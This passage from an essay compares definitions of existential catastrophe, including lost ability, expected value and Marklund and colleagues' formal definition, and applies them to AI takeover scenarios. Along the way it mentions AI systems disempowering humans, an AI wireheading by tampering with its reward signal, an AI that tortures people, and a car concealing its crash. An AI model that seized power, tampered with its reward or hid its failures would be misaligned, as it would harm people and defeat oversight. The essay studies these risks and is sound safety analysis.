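Ord avoids some of these difficulties by separating the agents whose abilities matter from the beings whose welfare matters. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but doesn't think that only humans count. In the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord focuses on humanity because no other known beings can respond to moral arguments, so if humans fail, nobody is left to push the world towards what is best or just. The value of what humans do depends partly on how they treat animals, but the animals' own abilities aren't part of the potential. If humans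 somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord's "humanity" includes them too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also rejects a biological boundary, and uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. People might evolve, or change themselves with technology, until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom argues that this needn't be a catastrophe, because there is no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If only *Homo sapiens* counted, this change would be treated as a total loss of humanity's abilities, even if each generation was more capable than the last.

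Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants", because intelligent life could also arise on Earth without human help, for instance after humans had died out or moved elsewhere. There may also be moral agents on other planets. Defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of the universe's potential for value would include all of them, but then the destruction of humanity might not qualify if others were likely to make good use of the resources humans left behind. Convergence Analysis therefore keeps Ord's definition and accepts that an existential catastrophe could in theory turn out not to be very bad.

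Ord's boundary can't simply be added to a value-neutral definition, because it changes which AI takeovers count as catastrophes. Suppose AI systems that respond to moral reasons at least as well as people do take all power from people. If these systems count as part of humanity, then humanity has lost nothing, even though every human being is powerless. Systems that want only paperclips wouldn't count, so their takeover would be a total loss. People might have exactly the same abilities left in both cases, so telling the two takeovers apart requires judging whether the machines are moral agents.

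## Definitions that rely on human values openly

The lost-ability definition depends in several places on judgments about what matters to people, such as how finely to describe the world. One response is to define catastrophe by human values from the start. Much of the case for doing so comes from a dispute about impact measures, which are numbers used to limit how much an AI changes the world.

### Whether values can be left out

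Rohin Shah, who had already doubted that an impact measure could stay agnostic about values, turned the doubt into a general claim in a 2018 discussion with Turner. According to Shah, no impact measure can have all three of these properties:

- **Objectivity:** it doesn't depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- **Usefulness:** the AI can still do useful things.

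It is easy to make a measure that has any two of the properties of being objective, safe and useful. A measure that prohibitively penalises every action except doing nothing is objective and safe, but makes the AI useless. A measure that never penalises anything is objective and useful, but not safe. A measure that penalises exactly what people would find terrible is safe and useful, but only because it contains their values.

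The claim covers every possible measure, including those not yet invented. Shah acknowledged having neither a proof of it nor an argument strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. After Turner objected, Shah settled on the weaker claim that anyone proposing a measure should explain why the reasoning doesn't apply to it.

In Shah's examples, an AI that must keep its effects small couldn't deflect an asteroid on course to wipe people out, even if it knew they wanted it to. It also couldn't build self-replicating space probes for people who were unable to build them alone. Turner thought it could build the probes, but hadn't yet published the reasoning.

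Turner also pointed out that the proposed measure depends on what people want without containing a description of it. An AI loses most of its abilities if people switch it off, so a plan they would strongly disapprove of gets a higher penalty. Shah welcomed this but said that the more a measure relies on people's approval, the less agnostic it is about their values. Turner maintained that the measure needs no value learning as an input. Both were right in a way, since nobody has to write down what people want, but the penalty for the same plan would change if people wanted something else.

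Turner also warned that it is easy to confuse "it really can't be done" with "I don't presently see how to do it". Turner thought researchers had struggled with impact measures partly because they wrongly believed claims of impossibility.

Victoria Krakovna, who had designed impact measures herself, mostly agreed with Shah. In 2021 she told the AXRP podcast that a measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful in the way people want. The host had compared a butterfly whose wings change the next year's weather with someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change the weather enormously, but people care about only one of the changes. Krakovna added an example from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special to somebody.

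Krakovna didn't think it was very important to keep human values out of impact measures. A measure that included some human preferences would still be a separate part of the AI's objective, and people might find it easier to understand than one large objective learned all at once.

Armstrong has also argued that people need values even to say which effects are large. Suppose an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, and over a billion years this shifts the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, this effect is far larger than killing every human, but nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to correct the orbits.

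Defining catastrophe as lost ability handles this example well, because a slightly different orbit hardly affects what anyone can do, whereas death affects almost everything. Even a measure that needs information about human values may need very little. It could use the fact that people would rather live than keep the planets exactly on course, without a full account of what they want out of life.

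### Acceptable and unacceptable failures

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI alignment, made a different argument in 2020, about *inner alignment*. This is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its trainers intended, even in situations that never came up in training. He called a system's behaviour catastrophic if it was so bad that people would prefer the system to fail completely.

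In Barnett's example, a simulated spacecraft learns to land on a pad. During training, every pad is red and stands between flags, so the rule "land on red" fits the rewards as well as the rule "land between flags". Later the craft comes across a crater painted red. People would want it to look for the flags, but it couldn't have learned that from the rewards. Telling it to prefer the simpler rule may not help, since the rule about red could easily be the simpler one. Barnett also noted that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

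Barnett concluded that nobody can consistently separate acceptable failures from unacceptable ones without inferring what people value. In Paul Christiano's earlier example of the distinction, the trainer of a self-driving car might decide that crashing is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering up the crash is not. The size of the effects doesn't explain the difference, because a cover-up may change the world far less than the crash did.

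Turner replied that people should be more careful about saying that a problem requires value-laden information, because one definition of the problem may require it while another way of getting the same behaviour does not. For example, building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require a full account of human values, even if it seems to need a list of every bad thing to avoid.

Turner suggested testing such arguments on *wireheading*, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. A well-known remedy is to have the AI judge every plan by its current goal, so that a plan that only changes the signal achieves nothing. This works without a general description of human values, even though it might seem that the AI would need to know which changes to the signal people would approve of.

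Turner also guessed, with low confidence, that an impact measure could have any two of three properties: large effects, no built-in description of the world, and few or no assumptions about values. An AI that avoided catastrophes and still did a lot of good might therefore need a built-in description of the world but little information about human preferences. Barnett said this would be surprising if true.

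### Definitions and devices

Shah, Krakovna and Armstrong were discussing what to put inside an AI to keep it safe. A definition of catastrophe only has to classify events, just as a definition of "earthquake" needn't help anyone prevent earthquakes, so Shah's requirement of usefulness doesn't directly apply to it.

A definition that called every event a catastrophe would never miss one, so a definition must also exclude events that aren't catastrophes. Applied to definitions, Shah's claim is that no definition can leave out human values while including every catastrophe and excluding everything else. The lost-ability definition seems to confirm this. It ranks a year in which everyone is in agony as no worse than a year in which everyone is in a coma, and it can count the loss of thousands of wines as worse than the loss of a hospital.

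Mistakes matter less in a definition than in a rule that a powerful machine follows. People can use an imperfect definition to talk about asteroids and wars, and ignore the cases where it gives odd results. A machine that searches millions of plans for one that its rule permits may well find those cases and act on them.

Barnett's argument about training a machine relies on a definition of catastrophe that refers to what people would prefer, so catastrophes in Barnett's sense depend on human values almost by definition. This has little bearing on Turner's definition, under which a loss of ability counts whether or not people would have preferred the machine to fail.

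### Baseline value and orthogonal value

A definition can also refer to human values without anyone having to describe them, if its purpose is to help prove theorems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this approach in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They imagine a designer deciding whether to deploy an AI. A reward function represents the designer's true preferences. The designer could write this function down given enough time but hasn't, so they are uncertain what it is. The AI's *performance*, *V*, is the discounted total reward the designer should expect from deploying it.

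Theoretical work usually compares an AI's performance with the best or the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues think neither comparison identifies catastrophes. An AI can fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good. The worst possible performance would take a capable and malicious AI, but people usually worry about an AI that causes harm while pursuing something else. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

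They use two other reference points. The *baseline value*, *V*∅, is the total the designer should expect if nobody deploys the AI. Any catastrophe must bring the total below this baseline, but so does a minor accident, such as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition must also measure how large the loss is.

The *orthogonal value*, *V*⊥, is the expected total reward for an imaginary course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of the reward function. Many sequences meet that condition, so the definition uses the one with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the distribution that the shortest computer program can describe.

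For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if:

*V* ≤ η*V*⊥ + (1 − η)*V*∅

This means that deploying the AI eliminates at least a fraction η of the gap between the two reference points. With η = 0, any performance no better than the baseline qualifies. With η = 1, performance must be at least as bad as in a world unrelated to the designer's wishes.

The condition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. People have already improved the world to suit themselves, they will probably go on doing so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to their surroundings. For example, people evolved to want roughly the amount of oxygen that was already in the air.

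### A grid and a city made of blocks

Marklund and colleagues calculate the two values exactly on a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The designer wants the world to be near a good square and far from a bad one. Each of these squares is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid. Reward is close to 1 at the good square, close to −1 at the bad square, and near 0 far from both. Past human effort has brought the world fairly close to the good square. At each step without the AI, the world moves one square closer to it with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put.

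With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. If the world stayed where it was, the value would be about 4.1, and the improvements people would keep making add another 3.7. Staying on the good square forever would be worth a little under 10.

The orthogonal value is 0. Before anyone knows where the good and bad squares are, each square on the grid is as likely to be near a good one as a bad one, so its expected reward is 0. Any path chosen without that knowledge therefore has an expected total of 0. An AI's performance is 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or lower, and 0.9-catastrophic at 0.78 or lower.

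Marklund and colleagues admit that nothing that happens on a grid looks much like a catastrophe, so they turn to Minecraft, a computer game where players build things out of blocks. Their designer wants a particular city and has spent a long time building it. The designer has a phobia of spiders and would hate a city of spider-shaped buildings even more than having no city.

The game world has a billion cells, and each can hold any of 440 kinds of block, so there are 440 to the power of a billion possible worlds. One very simple distribution makes all of them equally likely. Writing it takes only 12 symbols of Python code, not counting the parts that every program shares. A world drawn from it would almost certainly be a meaningless jumble without a single decent building, which would be a catastrophe for someone who has spent years on a city.

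Marklund and colleagues think it very unlikely that another equally simple distribution produces good worlds, because a program would have to describe parks or houses to produce them reliably, and 12 symbols aren't enough. Nor are they enough to describe spider buildings, so the orthogonal value is disastrous but still far better than the worst case. This argument is informal but persuasive for anything as intricate as a city.

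### The choice of programming language

The definition also depends on a hidden choice of programming language, because the language determines which distribution is simplest. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the designer's ideal city. The simplest course of events might then be one in which that city exists forever. In that case, the orthogonal value would be higher than the baseline, and the condition would no longer make sense.

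Marklund and colleagues call such languages "pathological" and expect every commonly used language to give the same result as Python. They prove that a simple distribution can't assign much probability to complicated worlds, whatever the language. But the language also determines which worlds count as complicated, so the proof doesn't rule out the pathological ones. They leave open whether there is a deeper reason that worlds that are simple to describe in ordinary languages are rarely good.

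The threshold for catastrophe might differ even between ordinary languages. Suppose the baseline is worth 100 to the designer, a jumble of blocks 0 and a completely empty world 20. Performance is 0.9-catastrophic at 10 or below in a language where the jumble is simplest, and at 28 or below in one where the empty world is simplest. An AI with a performance of 15 would meet the condition only in the second language.

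This is still a smaller problem than the one a simplicity-weighted goal distribution has. The language only has to pick out one bad course of events, rather than set the weight of every goal, and nearly all the candidate courses are bad. The definition is robust in this way because it assumes a reward function that already ranks the worlds correctly.

Marklund and colleagues originally used a different benchmark, the outcome a maximally competent AI would produce if its goal were unrelated to human preferences. They dropped it because the definition would then have worked only if such an AI really was disastrous. That assumption is close to the conjecture in TurnTrout's essay, so a definition that relied on it couldn't help anyone test the conjecture.

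Like non-obstruction, their final definition may wrongly excuse an AI that kills people who would soon have died anyway, because the baseline is already very low.

### Humanity's potential

Writers on existential risk also rely openly on human values. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of humanity's long-term potential, as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or the survival of civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value.

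Potential, like attainable utility, is about what people could still achieve. But Ord judges the results by one standard, how valuable the future would be, whereas the many-goals definition uses a range of standards, most of which nobody holds.

Ord deliberately left open how the futures available to humanity determine its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers three answers. They are easiest to compare on a scale where immediate, painless extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100. Suppose the expected value of the future is 60, and then a dictatorship takes over the world. The future is worth 0 if the dictatorship lasts, and there is only a 1% chance that people will overthrow it and go on to the best possible future.

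One answer is that potential is the value of the best future still possible. By that standard, the dictatorship has destroyed no potential, because a future worth 100 is still possible. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity.

Another definition treats potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This is attainable utility with humanity as a single agent and the value of the future as its goal. Greaves objects that people fear many catastrophe scenarios because humanity won't follow the best course. For example, a dictatorship does little damage to potential if we assume that everyone, presumably including the dictators, will do what is best.

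The remaining answer is that potential is the expected value of the future. That value falls from 60 to 1 under the dictatorship, a loss of 98%. Greaves suggests that this is the right way to understand potential but does not claim that the argument is conclusive. An existential catastrophe is then an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves would accept either 50% or 90% as a large fraction.

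If this is right, a definition that uses only one standard of value has little need for the idea of ability. Once we stop assuming ideal behaviour, what people could achieve is the same as what they will probably achieve. The many-goals definition can use realistic predictions of behaviour and still capture ability, because it measures how well people would do *if* they took up each of many goals. An expected value reflects only how things will go given the goals people actually have.

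One complication is that expected value also falls when people get bad news. Greaves describes a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow. When its subjects find this out, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictators took over. Greaves's solution is to ask how things would go if an event happened, keeping fixed everything the event doesn't cause. The discovery doesn't make the dictatorship any more secure, so it isn't a catastrophe.

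Greaves finds only one existing definition of catastrophe free of value judgments, the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. It is too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A definition based on lost ability could cover both without explicit value judgments. But as Greaves points out about descriptive definitions in general, people who replace a word like "bad" with a description choose one that fits the cases they already think are bad.

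### Disempowerment as a separate premise

Anyone who defines catastrophe by the value of the future has to argue that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The lost-ability definition makes that step unnecessary. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes the step his last of six premises: the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of roughly all humans would be an existential catastrophe.

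Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 95%, assuming the other five are true. His estimates for those five, which run from the feasibility of building powerful AI by 2070 to the disempowerment itself, multiply to about 5.4%, and including the last premise lowers the total to about 5.1%. (In 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) Calling disempowerment a catastrophe by definition would therefore have changed the total very little, but it would have hidden a real question about how good a future run by AI would be.

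It might be quite good if AI systems with different starting points all came to share the same worthwhile aims as they became more intelligent. Carlsmith doubts that they would do so just because those aims are right. Making a machine more intelligent won't make it try to win at chess if it was programmed to lose. Carlsmith mentions other grounds for optimism, for example that AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might share some human aims.

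The word "unintentional" excludes cases where people give up power on purpose. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, but that people should choose it with full knowledge of what they are doing. The lost-ability definition has no such exception. People who knowingly and permanently hand over their power to rulers who will not help them with most goals lose as much ability as if someone had taken it.

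*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate kind of existential catastrophe, alongside outcomes such as irreversible collapse and extinction. It doesn't place these outcomes on a single scale of severity, so it doesn't have to say whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction. But it still needs a standard of value, because it defines existential risk in terms of humanity's potential.

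### Four cases

The definitions give different answers about these four cases:

- An asteroid kills everyone.
- A benevolent ruler permanently gives people one very good future, worth 80, and would refuse to help them pursue any other.
- An AI tortures everyone for as long as it can, which makes the future worth −500.
- People keep all their power and use it to build a terrible world, in which they breed vast numbers of animals that live in agony. Nothing prevents them from stopping, but they almost certainly won't, and the expected value of the future is −20.

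Before each event, people can bring about any of nine futures, the best worth 100, and the expected value is 60. For lost ability, the table gives the average best value across random goals, which was 0.9 with nine futures and 0.5 with one. For Marklund and colleagues' definition, each intruder counts as the AI that somebody deploys, and the assumed values are a baseline of 60, an orthogonal value of 0 and η = 0.9, so the limit is 6. Under the other two definitions, a catastrophe is a loss of more than half.

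| Case | Lost ability | Best future still possible | Expected value | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | yes (0.5) | yes (0) | yes (0) | yes (0) |
| Benevolent ruler | yes (0.5) | no (80) | no (80) | no (80) |
| AI that tortures | yes (0.5) | yes (−500) | yes (−500) | yes (−500) |
| Free people, terrible world | no (0.9) | no (100) | yes (−20) | no AI to judge |

All four definitions count the asteroid as a catastrophe, but those that use values do so only because, in the example, the future is worth having. Greaves notes that some people doubt that it is, for instance because they think preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness, or because humans do so much harm to other animals. They could still agree that the asteroid destroys human abilities, so defining catastrophe as lost ability lets them describe the event without first settling whether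 the future is worth having.

The benevolent ruler and the asteroid reduce people's abilities equally, because each leaves them with a single future. A ruler who would help with any goal wouldn't reduce their abilities at all, as in the granting AI example. Under the value-based definitions, even the inflexible ruler causes no catastrophe, which seems correct if 80 is the right figure. But that figure might be wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that people have misjudged what they want and the ruler's future is worth nothing. Its expected value is then only 40, and people can't correct the mistake if they discover it. An expected value can account for this doubt, but only if whoever calculates it thinks to include it. A definition based on lost ability covers this danger even when nobody suspects a mistake.

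The definition based on lost ability works least well for the AI that tortures people, as Sauer's objection implied. The value-based definitions measure how much worse the torture makes the outcome. By the measure of Marklund and colleagues, the AI has destroyed value equal to more than nine times the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value.

A definition that relies on values can still handle suffering badly. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction. But Greaves suggests that we might want to require a catastrophe to be permanent, to concentrate on more realistic dangers, and that requirement would exclude the sadist's crime.

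If free people build a terrible world, only the definition based on expected value counts this as a catastrophe. The lost-ability definition doesn't, because they have lost no ability. A definition based on the best future still possible doesn't either, because they could always change course.

The definition by Marklund and colleagues doesn't apply if people build this terrible world without an AI. The world then becomes the baseline, and any AI they deploy later will look harmless as long as it doesn't make things much worse. If an AI does help build the world, the definition's verdict depends on what the AI's designer wants, and a designer who doesn't care about the animals may be very happy with the result. Greaves's definition avoids these problems only if the people applying it care more about the animals than the builders did.
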